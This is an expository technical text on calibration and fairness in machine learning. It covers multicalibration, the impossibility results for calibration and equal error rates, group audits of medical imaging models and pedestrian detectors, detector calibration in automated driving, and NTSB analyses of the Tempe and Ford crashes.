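Even on images, a clear and stable map may show a network using the wrong evidence. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that only keep explanations stable, and adds a training goal that steers the network towards chosen features. Such a goal might be needed for the X-rays from hospital A, because adversarial training alone could make the classifier depend even more on the metal letter. The letter is bright and sharp, so a small alteration cannot hide it, whereas faint cloudiness in a lung is easier to disturb.

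## Fairness: calibration and explanations across groups of people

Suppose a network gives 1,000 patients a 0.70 probability of pneumonia, and 700 of them have it. The network is calibrated at that score. But 900 of the patients belong to one group, and 648 of them (72%) have pneumonia. The other 100 belong to a smaller group, and 52 of them have it. The score is 2 percentage points too low for the larger group and 18 points too high for the smaller one. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it gives everyone with the same logits the same new probability. Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem for patients with an unusual medical history, who are too few to affect a model's overall calibration error much.

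### Group calibration and multicalibration

Group calibration applies the definition of calibration to each group separately. If p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 for people who have it, then

P(y = 1 | p = v, group = g) = v for every score v and every group g

A network can meet this standard for several broad groups and still fail where they overlap. In this example, it gives all 400 patients a probability of 0.5:

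| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30 of 100 ill | 70 of 100 ill | 100 of 200 ill |
| 50 and over | 70 of 100 ill | 30 of 100 ill | 100 of 200 ill |
| All ages | 100 of 200 ill | 100 of 200 ill | 200 of 400 ill |

The score is right on average for women, men, younger people and older people, but it is wrong by 0.2 for every combination of age and sex.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration to deal with such cases. It requires calibration, within a tolerance α, for every group S in a large collection C whose groups may overlap:

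|E[y − p | p = v, person in S]| ≤ α for every S in C and every score v

The full definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because there may be few people with a given score. The collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four recorded attributes, which need not include race or sex. Covering every conceivable group would require perfect predictions, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to groups that a simple enough computation can identify from the data.

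Their algorithm corrects an existing model:

1. Sort the predictions into score levels, for example ten.
2. For each group and level, compare the average prediction with the share of people who are ill.
3. If the gap is larger than α, shift the predictions for that group at that level to close it.
4. Repeat until no gap is larger than α.

In the example, the first correction might lower the score of women under 50 to 0.3. The women who still have a score of 0.5 are all 50 or over, and 70% of them are ill, so a gap appears for women as a whole and the search continues. Correcting the scores of all four combinations lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. Closing a gap of size d for a share s of the people lowers the Brier score by s · d², and the Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the search must end.

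Multicalibration therefore does not have to make predictions less accurate, although *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the corrected model becomes more complex. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores the corrections as a list and applies them in their original order to each new patient's prediction.

The main drawback is the amount of labelled data needed. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound, the number of labelled cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving that share would multiply the number of cases by 64. They also derive a better bound, but small groups remain the hardest to protect.

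### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A network can be calibrated for two groups and still miss far more ill people in one of them. In the next example, each group has 120 people, everyone receives a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and a doctor follows up anyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 60, of whom 48 are ill | 20, of whom 16 are ill |
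| People with a score of 0.2 | 60, of whom 12 are ill | 100, of whom 20 are ill |
| Base rate of illness | 60 of 120 (50%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Ill people missed | 12 of 60 (20%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Healthy people flagged | 12 of 60 (20%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But an ill person in group B is almost three times as likely to go without follow-up as an ill person in group A, and a healthy person in group A is about four times as likely to have unnecessary follow-up as a healthy person in group B.

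Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no scoring method can avoid this kind of conflict unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. In all other cases, scores cannot meet three conditions at once: they are calibrated within each group, ill people have the same average score in both groups, and healthy people have the same average score in both groups. The example fails the second condition because the average score of ill people is 0.68 in group A and 0.47 in group B.

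The proof takes only a few lines. Let μ be a group's base rate, a the average score of its ill members and b the average score of its healthy members. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to μ, so

μa + (1 − μ)b = μ, and therefore b / (1 − a) = μ / (1 − μ)

If a and b are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is too, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where a = 1 and b = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data have nearly equal base rates or allow nearly perfect prediction.

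Alexandra Chouldechova published a related result in 2017 for yes-or-no decisions. If V is the share of flagged people who are ill, then

false alarm rate = μ / (1 − μ) · (1 − V) / V · (1 − miss rate)

In the example, V is 0.8 in both groups. If two groups have the same V and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ.

### Which criterion should give way

The dispute became public over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and colleagues argued that it was biased because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that each side relied on a different fairness condition, and they deliberately do not recommend one.

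People who favour equal error rates argue that a healthy person, or a defendant who will not reoffend, should not face a higher risk of a mistake because of their group. People who favour calibration argue that if a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk in one group and 60% in another, anyone who acts on the score has a reason to treat people with equal scores differently by group.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues favor calibration and explain why with an example about rain. A forecaster gives one city a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 0.2 chance. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts could hardly be better, yet the sunny days in the first city were given a much higher chance of rain than those in the second. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the unequal errors are not a sign of discrimination.

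However, calibration alone is a weak protection. A program could satisfy it by giving everyone in group B the base rate of 0.3, and would then miss all 36 ill people. Milder versions can arise without any intent to discriminate. According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to receive less extreme scores, so fewer of their members reach the top of a list ranked by risk. Multicalibration helps only if its collection of groups includes some that separate the ill from the healthy within group B.

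Biased records make both criteria unreliable. If doctors have often overlooked a disease in group B, a network can match their diagnoses perfectly and still underestimate that group's risk. Error rates calculated from the same diagnoses will also be wrong.

Forcing the error rates to be equal can also do harm. In the example, a hospital could equalize them by following up only 61% of the people in group A who score 0.8, chosen at random, and adding 8% of those in group B who score 0.2. It would then miss 51% of ill people and flag 12% of healthy people in each group. But it would miss about 19 more ill people in group A and find fewer than two more in group B. Calibration is therefore the harder criterion to give up when a doctor reads the probability. A large gap in missed cases is still a good reason to gather better information about group B, since the two criteria conflict less as predictions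 get closer to perfect.

### Calibration gaps in medical images

In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited the program that won a 2020 contest for detecting melanoma in skin photographs. They trained other models to use details such as age, sex and hospital to predict where the program's risk estimates would be wrong, then checked those predictions on other cases. The program overestimated risk for at least one group and underestimated it for at least one other. Age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to the errors, and sex often came next. A comparison of how well the program ranked melanomas above harmless moles had found no significant difference between men and women.

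We can't tell from the audit how large the gaps are. Dominique and colleagues do not report a calibration error for each group, and they set the tolerance at zero, so with enough images even a trivial error would count. They also had too little data to say much about skin tone. Only one data set recorded it, and of its 603 cases, 22 had the fourth of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from lightest to darkest, and none had the fifth or sixth.

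*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) compared skin tones using Brazilian photographs in which light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1. On several measures, including the ECE, a skin cancer detection network appeared worse calibrated for dark-skinned people. When the researchers reduced the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences were no longer significant.

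Small groups look worse calibrated because sampling noise inflates their ECE more. At a score of 0.7, chance typically shifts the observed frequency by about 0.02 among 400 people but by about 0.08 among 20. An auditor might therefore report that a perfectly calibrated network has four times the calibration error for the smaller group.

Ricci Lara and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations where they knew the true probabilities. It was strongest for well-calibrated models, so it matters most after engineers have corrected a network's confidence. Measures based on how much recalibration improves the Brier score or the log loss were much less sensitive to group size. Comparing groups of equal size removes the distortion but also makes real differences harder to detect, so the Brazilian result does not show that the network was equally calibrated for everyone.

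Other comparisons also give mixed or inconclusive results. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found that models built on MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, were overconfident, but found no difference between men and women in how well the models detected collapsed lungs. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, accuracy was highest for people under 40. But 159 of the 209 images from this age group showed ordinary moles and only 2 showed melanoma, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the network recognizes melanoma in young people.

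The evidence on error rates is stronger. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals, using one cutoff per model for all patients. Within each hospital, no model differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked X-rays with a finding above those without it. But false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the second, it was 6.

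Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of those from White patients. When the finding was present, the model detected it in 50% of X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% of those from White patients. Groups A and B in the worked example differ in the same way, even though their scores are perfectly calibrated. The gaps between patient groups therefore do not prove that the models were miscalibrated for any group, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not measure calibration.

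They suggest that hospitals examine the cutoff for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test separate cutoffs. Training the image encoders on racially balanced data did not remove the gaps. Their study also shows how easily an audit can find differences that aren't real. When they shuffled race at random among patients and treated every X-ray as independent, about half of the tests comparing false alarms between groups still found a significant difference. Resampling whole patients, with all their X-rays, reduced this to about 5%, the rate expected by chance.

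### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A car should detect every person in a street scene, so researchers compare the share of each group that a detector misses. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for eight detectors on four datasets of street images. The table gives the averages from the latest version of the study.

| Group | Missed | Comparison group | Missed |
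|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | Adults | 23.8% |
| Women | 21.5% | Men | 20.3% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | Light-skinned people | 30.2% |
| Women at night | 36.6% | Men at night | 33.2% |

The gap in miss rate between children and adults was significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and data set. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate of the eight detectors, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. The overall gap of 20 points understates the problem, since the gap was 22 points by day and 25 at night. The overall figure is smaller because a larger share of the labelled children than of the labelled adults appeared in daytime images, where detection is easier.

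Children are smaller than adults, and Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians detectors missed tended to be small in the image. They did not compare children with adults of the same apparent size, so it is unclear whether size explains the whole gap. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) includes this kind of check in its study of how pose and partly hidden bodies affect detection.

The average difference by skin tone was not significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, by 2 to 4 points, and none of the four specialised pedestrian detectors showed a significant difference. These results do not support earlier reports, cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, that detectors more often miss people with darker skin. However, only one of the four data sets had skin-tone labels, and it included just 789 dark-skinned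 pedestrians. All eight detector designs date from 2021 or earlier.

These miss rates do not show whether a detector's confidence is calibrated for children. Low confidence that a small, distant shape is a person may be accurate. If it is, the engineers' choice of confidence cutoff contributes to the gap, and a lower cutoff would detect more children but also cause more false alarms.

### Whether explanations are equally faithful for everyone

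Explanations can also be better for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, one part of faithfulness, on four tabular datasets covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity is how often the simple model behind an explanation gives the same answer as the model it explains.

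When LIME explained a neural network that predicted bar exam results, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. Fidelity differed between men and women by 21 points on income data, but by only 1.4 points on intensive care data. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

SHAP was guaranteed to have no gap when it used every feature, because its credits always add up to the model's output. The test therefore cannot show whether SHAP divides the credit correctly. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

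An explanation can make a biased model look fair if its errors differ between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the amount of bias an explanation hides or adds equals the difference between its average errors for the two groups. Suppose a network predicts disease for 40% of men and 30% of women, while the simple model used to explain it predicts disease for 36% and 34%. The explanation is 4 points too low for men and 4 points too high for women, so it hides 8 points of the 10-point difference. If it were 4 points too low for both groups, it would show the full difference.

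Retraining the explanation models with more weight on difficult cases or small groups reduced some gaps but not others. Making the bar exam network itself fairer cut one gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points for a decision tree that imitated the network, but a second, ranking-based measure did not improve.

All this evidence comes from tabular data, so it does not show that saliency maps are less faithful for some patients. A hospital could check this by running deletion tests separately for each patient group, with the same number of images per group.

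### Whether explanations reveal reliance on a protected trait

Feature importances can reveal a model's reliance on sex or race when the trait is an input. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (2022), an attacker who saw only the importance score for that input could usually work out the person's sex or race, so publishing such explanations can expose private information.

Deleting a protected feature from the inputs does not necessarily make the model fair, and it makes the feature's influence harder to trace. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (2021) found that removing a protected feature had little effect on fairness when a correlated feature remained. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019) recommends checking the model's most important features for such substitutes, for example surname and postcode in a loan application. This works only if the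 person checking recognises the substitute.

Images are harder because a trait may leave no single visible mark. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that a program could predict race from a chest X-ray network's internal values, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists cannot identify race from these images. The result shows that the network contains information about race, but not that it uses this information for diagnosis.

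A saliency map is unlikely to show whether a network uses a patient's group in its prediction. Suppose a network raises the probability of disease by 0.10 for one group, which it recognises from faint differences in brightness across 10,000 pixels. The average credit per pixel is 0.00001, and the pixels lie in the same lungs that a radiologist would examine. Even a perfectly faithful map would therefore look reassuring.

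Attribution maps are more useful when the cue is visible and confined to one place. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) traces a network's output to its internal features and identifies what each one detects. In a network that classified faces by sex, this revealed a feature for the collars of suits and shirts that counted as evidence against "female", whereas an ordinary map might only have marked the collar.

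Changing what information a network can use gives stronger evidence of what it relies on than an explanation map does. *FairLLaVA* (2026) trains a medical vision-language model to carry less demographic information in its internal values, and reports that this narrows the performance gap between groups. If the gap shrinks when this information is reduced, the model was probably using it.

Reliance on a trait is not always harmful, however. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* examined a clinical risk model that uses patient data instead of images. Without race and ethnicity, the model predicted only 61 cases for every 100 that occurred among Black women who had yearly screening, and 128 for every 100 among Asian women. When race and ethnicity were included, the predicted and actual numbers matched in both groups. A list of feature importances would show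 that the model uses race, but only a calibration test for each group would show that the model underestimates Black women's risk without it.

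## Confidence and explanation in automated driving

Most automated driving software works in stages. A detector finds objects in the sensor data and gives each one a class, a position and a confidence. A tracker links detections of the same object over time and estimates its speed. A prediction stage forecasts where the object may go, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Each stage relies on numbers from the stage before, so an incorrect confidence can lead the planner to choose the wrong manoeuvre.

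### What a false 0.95 or a false 0.3 does

Detectors propose many more candidates than there are objects, so the software discards those with confidence scores below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.4 and a real pedestrian scores 0.3, the tracker never receives the detection and the planner treats that part of the road as empty. A shadow that scores 0.95 can make the car brake hard unnecessarily, perhaps with another car close behind.

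Tracking can make overconfidence worse. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If the shadow gets 0.95 in three successive frames and the tracker treats them as independent evidence, the odds grow to 19³, or 6,859 to 1. But all three frames show the same shadow, so the second and third add almost no new evidence.

Overconfidence about an object's position is also dangerous. Suppose radar places an obstacle 20 metres ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, and the camera places it at 24 metres with a stated error of 0.5 metres. Trackers commonly weight each measurement by one over its squared error, which gives 23.2 metres. If the camera's real error is 2 metres, the estimate should be 20.8 metres, so the car overestimates the distance by 2.4 metres.

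Small probabilities matter most for the planner. Suppose hitting someone is 99 times as bad as braking hard needlessly. Braking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above 1%. The planner would brake whether it received a probability of 0.95 or 0.70, but if a true 5% were reported as 0.5%, it would not brake, which could be fatal.

Carmakers often require high confidence for emergency braking because they fear false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such system in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Two Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at night in 2024, killing three people. Their automatic brakes needed high confidence from the combined radar and camera data, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle in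 those conditions. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's records first show the stopped vehicle 0.4 seconds before the car hit it at about 72 miles (116 kilometres) an hour. The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, who were distracted and, in Philadelphia, also impaired by alcohol. Recalibration might not have helped, because the system's low confidence may have been accurate. In that case, Ford would have needed better sensors or a lower confidence threshold for braking.

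### Measures for detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector also has to decide how many objects there are and where. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, therefore use the detection ECE, which compares confidence with precision, the share of detections that match a real object:

detection ECE = Σ_b (|D_b| / n) · |mean confidence in D_b − precision in D_b|

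Here D_b is the set of detections in confidence bin b, and n is the total number of detections.

Detection ECE does not account for objects that the detector misses. If a detector reports 100 pedestrians with confidence 0.9 and 90 of them are real, its detection ECE is 0, even if it missed 60 others. A report on a detector therefore also needs to include the share of objects missed, broken down by group, because detectors miss children far more often than adults.

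The result also depends on which candidates are included. Suppose a detector proposes 900 candidates. Thirty have confidence above 0.3 and a gap of 0.10, and the other 870 have confidence near zero and a gap of 0.005. The detection ECE is 0.10 for the 30 and 0.008 for all 900. Researchers usually apply a cutoff for this reason, but the cutoff removes the low-confidence candidates that would matter most to a cautious planner.

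Under a common rule, a detection is correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the real object's centre, a distance that can separate a pedestrian on the kerb from one in the lane. The location-aware ECE instead gives partial credit, which falls from 1 for a perfect position to 0 at 2 metres. After the best ordinary correction in *Query2Uncertainty*, a camera detector had a detection ECE of 3.0% but a location-aware ECE of 22.9%. For a lidar detector, which measures distance with laser pulses, the figures were 1.9% and 9.1%. High confidence that an object exists is therefore weak evidence of its exact position, especially when the detector has only cameras.

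Position, size and heading need uncertainties of their own. A detector can predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval that should contain the true value with probability p is

μ ± σ · Φ⁻¹(0.5 + p/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 metres, the 90% interval extends 0.82 metres each way. A tester counts how often the true value falls inside, its coverage, and averages the gap over all levels of p:

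miscalibration area = ∫₀¹ |coverage(p) − p| dp

If the real errors are always twice as large as stated, the miscalibration area is about 20%. The calculation includes only detections that match a real object, so it leaves out the worst position errors.

### Bad weather and another city

*Query2Uncertainty* tested corrections on nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore recorded with cameras, lidar and radar. The researchers also applied ten kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and missing cameras, at three levels of severity. Their own method adds a measure of how familiar each detected object is. The detector represents every candidate object as a list of 256 numbers, and a second model learns which lists are typical of correctly detected objects in the training data. The method can then use a higher temperature for an unfamiliar candidate:

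T(object) = T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · d))

Here d is how far the object's familiarity lies from the average, s is fitted to data, and γ limits the adjustment. Suppose T is 1.5 for a typical object and 1.8 for an unfamiliar one. A logit of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90 without correction. With correction, the confidence is 0.81 for the typical object and 0.77 for the unfamiliar one.

For the camera detector, the best-performing version applies isotonic regression to a mixture of confidence and familiarity. The table gives the detection ECE in percent, averaged over object classes and cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.60.

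| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, same for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, separate for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting each class separately, and familiarity added little. Familiarity helped more when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, cutting the error from 5.1% to 3.6%. Estimating familiarity took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. A simpler estimate took 0.6 milliseconds, but on corrupted camera data it only reduced the error to 7.43%, from 7.45% without any familiarity measure.

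Ensembles, which were among the best methods for image classifiers under shift, did badly here. An ensemble of six camera detectors had a detection ECE of 9.1% on clean data, slightly worse than a single uncorrected detector, and was less accurate. The software has to match boxes from the six detectors that belong to the same object, and it often merged small objects close together, such as traffic cones.

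### A detector that combines the properties

In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) built explanation, calibration and robustness into one detector and put a version of it in a car. The detector is a transformer that takes data from a lidar and six cameras. It divides the lidar's view from above into 180 × 180 cells and each camera's view into 40 × 100, for a total of 56,400 cells. It then uses six layers of attention to draw information from these cells for each candidate object.

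The explanation is a map of the attention weights. For each object detected with enough confidence, the software averages the weights over all layers, then keeps the highest value that any object gives to each piece of data. It also adds up the weights by sensor, so an engineer can see, for example, that a detection relied mostly on lidar. The detector already computes these weights, whereas LIME and SHAP would need many extra runs for every frame.

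Attention weights don't always show what determined an output, so Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the maps by masking. They removed lidar points and greyed out camera pixels, starting with those ranked highest in the map, and recorded a standard detection score. They then repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked data. The table gives the average score over all levels of masking (the area under each curve) on a scale from 0 to 100. Without masking, the detector scores 72.9.

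| Map | Highest-ranked data masked first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked data masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, average of layers | 12.2 | 65.7 |
| Attention, maximum of layers | 12.9 | 65.5 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.2 | 64.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Random | 52.2 | 52.5 |

All three attention maps outperformed Grad-CAM, the gradient-based method, in both tests. In the first test, the last layer alone did slightly better than the chosen average. The results are good evidence that the detector depends on the marked data, but the comparison did not include a map that marks every object in the scene, and such a map might also do well. The tests also score the whole scene, so they cannot show why the detector classified a particular object as a cyclist.

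Calibration improved greatly for detection confidence but only slightly for heading. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the corrections on 30% of the nuScenes validation data and tested them on the rest, counting only detections with confidence above 0.3. Detection ECE fell from 11.6% to 1.6% with temperature scaling and to 1.0% with Platt scaling. The miscalibration area fell from 1.2% to 0.8% for position and from 7.3% to 6.7% for heading. If the remaining heading miscalibration were the same for every object, the stated errors would be off by a factor of roughly 1.24. Heading matters because it helps the prediction stage distinguish a cyclist about to cross the road from one about to ride along it.

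To make the detector more robust, the researchers sometimes hid all the lidar data or all the camera data during training, so that it learned to work with either one alone. Under the ten kinds of corruption, the detector's scores were on average 7.2% higher than those of BEVFusion, an established detector, compared with 0.9% higher without this training. The gain was largest when the lidar had fewer beams or the sensors were out of alignment. The detector remained slightly worse than BEVFusion in unusual brightness, darkness and motion blur. The same training made two of the six designs they tested less robust, including BEVFusion.

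One system had all the properties, but they were tested separately. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured calibration and map quality on clean data, and used corrupted data only for detection scores. The 1.0% calibration error therefore may not hold in snow. In *Query2Uncertainty*, even the best corrections left errors of about 7% on corrupted data.

The test car ran a smaller version of the detector, retrained on the team's own recordings. This version took 24.4 milliseconds per frame on average and 28.8 milliseconds or less for 99% of frames. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 34 centimetres in 24.4 milliseconds. While the car drove, a screen inside it showed the detections, their uncertainty and the attention map, along with documents describing the model and its training data.

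The car used only lidar, so it did not test the combination of sensors that the robustness results depend on. Latency is the only performance figure given for it, and no experiment measured whether the screen helped anyone supervise the car. Beemelmanns and colleagues left fairness out of scope because they consider it mainly a matter of how developers collect and manage data.

### Driving models that give reasons

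Some networks predict a driving action and a reason for it together. *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi, 2026) studies a network that chooses among four actions, such as "stop or slow down", and 21 reasons, such as a red light or a pedestrian. The network accepts every label whose confidence is above a cutoff, usually 0.5. The paper tests cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9 and scores the results with F1, which balances missed labels against false ones.

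The best cutoff for actions was 0.3, with an F1 of 71.9 compared with 71.4 at 0.5. For reasons it was 0.4, with an F1 of 54.8 compared with 54.1 at 0.5. These gains are too small to matter much, but high cutoffs did much worse, with the F1 for reasons falling to 36.1 at 0.9. A best cutoff below 0.5 does not indicate miscalibration. When confidences are calibrated, accepting one more label raises F1 whenever its probability is more than half the current F1, so the best cutoff is always at or below 0.5. F1 also penalizes a missed "stop" and a needless one equally, which a planner should not do.

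The network did worse on 958 new images from Iran, which had about 19 times as many motorcycles and bicycles per image as the American test set. A carmaker that chose its cutoffs using data from American roads would need to check them again in Iran.

One part of this network predicts the action and another predicts the reason, both from the same image features, so the reasons do not cause the actions. The network can output "stop" because of something in the background and still give the red light as the reason. That reason is plausible, but only a faithfulness test could establish whether the network based the action on the red light.

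Such reasons are more attractive for end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands and so may leave an engineer no list of objects and forecasts to inspect. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction in words and outputs actions, and some can also write out their reasoning. An engineer can check a sentence such as "slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane" against the sensor recording. If the sentence is false, something went wrong, but even if it is true, the cyclist may not have caused the braking. In the medical models described earlier, a quarter or more of the answers did not follow the reasoning after it was edited. An engineer could run the same test on a driving model by changing "the light is green" to "the light is red" in its reasoning and checking whether the planned path changes.

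In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) measured the calibration of such models when controlling simulated robot arms rather than cars. They tested four models on tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, with 500 attempts per set of tasks. To measure confidence, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to the parts of its chosen action. They then compared this average with how often the whole task succeeded.

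In most of the tests that tracked confidence over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that a robot's confidence in its next movement may still be high after it has knocked over a bottle. The probability of an action measures how typical that action is for the model, not how likely the task is to succeed. The same distinction would apply to a car with high confidence in its steering that is on course for a collision.

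Zollo and Zemel also averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction while the robot still followed the original. This lowered the ECE in five of six settings, by up to about 40%. They found that confidence was too high for some parts of an action and too low for others, and proposed applying Platt scaling to each part separately. Steering and braking might also need separate corrections, but experiments on robot arms cannot establish that.

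### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report includes a log of how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
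| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and started again with an object that seemed to be standing still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

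The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, a feature meant to prevent false alarms. After that delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television show on a phone and had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

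The log contains no confidence values, so it can't be used to check whether the software was calibrated. But calibrated class probabilities alone would probably have changed little. If the software had correctly estimated a 0.40 chance of a vehicle, 0.35 of a bicycle and 0.25 of something else, but acted only on the highest probability, a slight change in these values would still have switched the class and erased her movement history.

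Calibrated forecasts of her path could have made more difference. Within the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted she would travel along the next lane. If it had also given a 5% chance that she would continue into the car's lane, a cautious planner would have started to slow down. A calibration check on earlier drives might also have revealed the fault by measuring how many objects forecast to be stationary just after a change of class were actually moving.

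After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when the object's class changed, and to stop holding back the brakes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version with these and other changes. Uber said this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the actual impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. Volvo, which made the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Assuming perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

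A saliency map would not have saved the pedestrian, because it would probably have marked her and the bicycle, which the sensors were already tracking, and the operator was not looking. The log of classes and predicted paths was more useful as an explanation, since it helped investigators discover that the system had discarded her movement history. An engineer who had examined the same kind of log from a recorded test drive might have found the fault before anyone died.

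### Who can use an explanation

The Tempe case supports the view that explanations are more useful to engineers and investigators than to the car while it is moving. The planner can use a calibrated probability, but it has no obvious use for a picture of the network's attention, and people can usually study such a picture only after the drive.

Even then, the car must have kept the right records. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's driver-assistance module saved data only for the two seconds before impact, and only about the vehicle directly ahead. The NTSB could not determine from this data when another car had swerved out of the way and revealed the stopped one. A log that helped explain such crashes would cover a longer period and include the objects the software rejected, with the confidence it assigned to each, since a rejected detection may help explain the crash.

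Software might still use explanations while the car is moving. For example, a monitor could reduce speed if most of a detection's attention went to a camera that another program had found was blinded by the sun. Beemelmanns and colleagues compute each sensor's share of the attention, which would make this possible, but they only display the shares.

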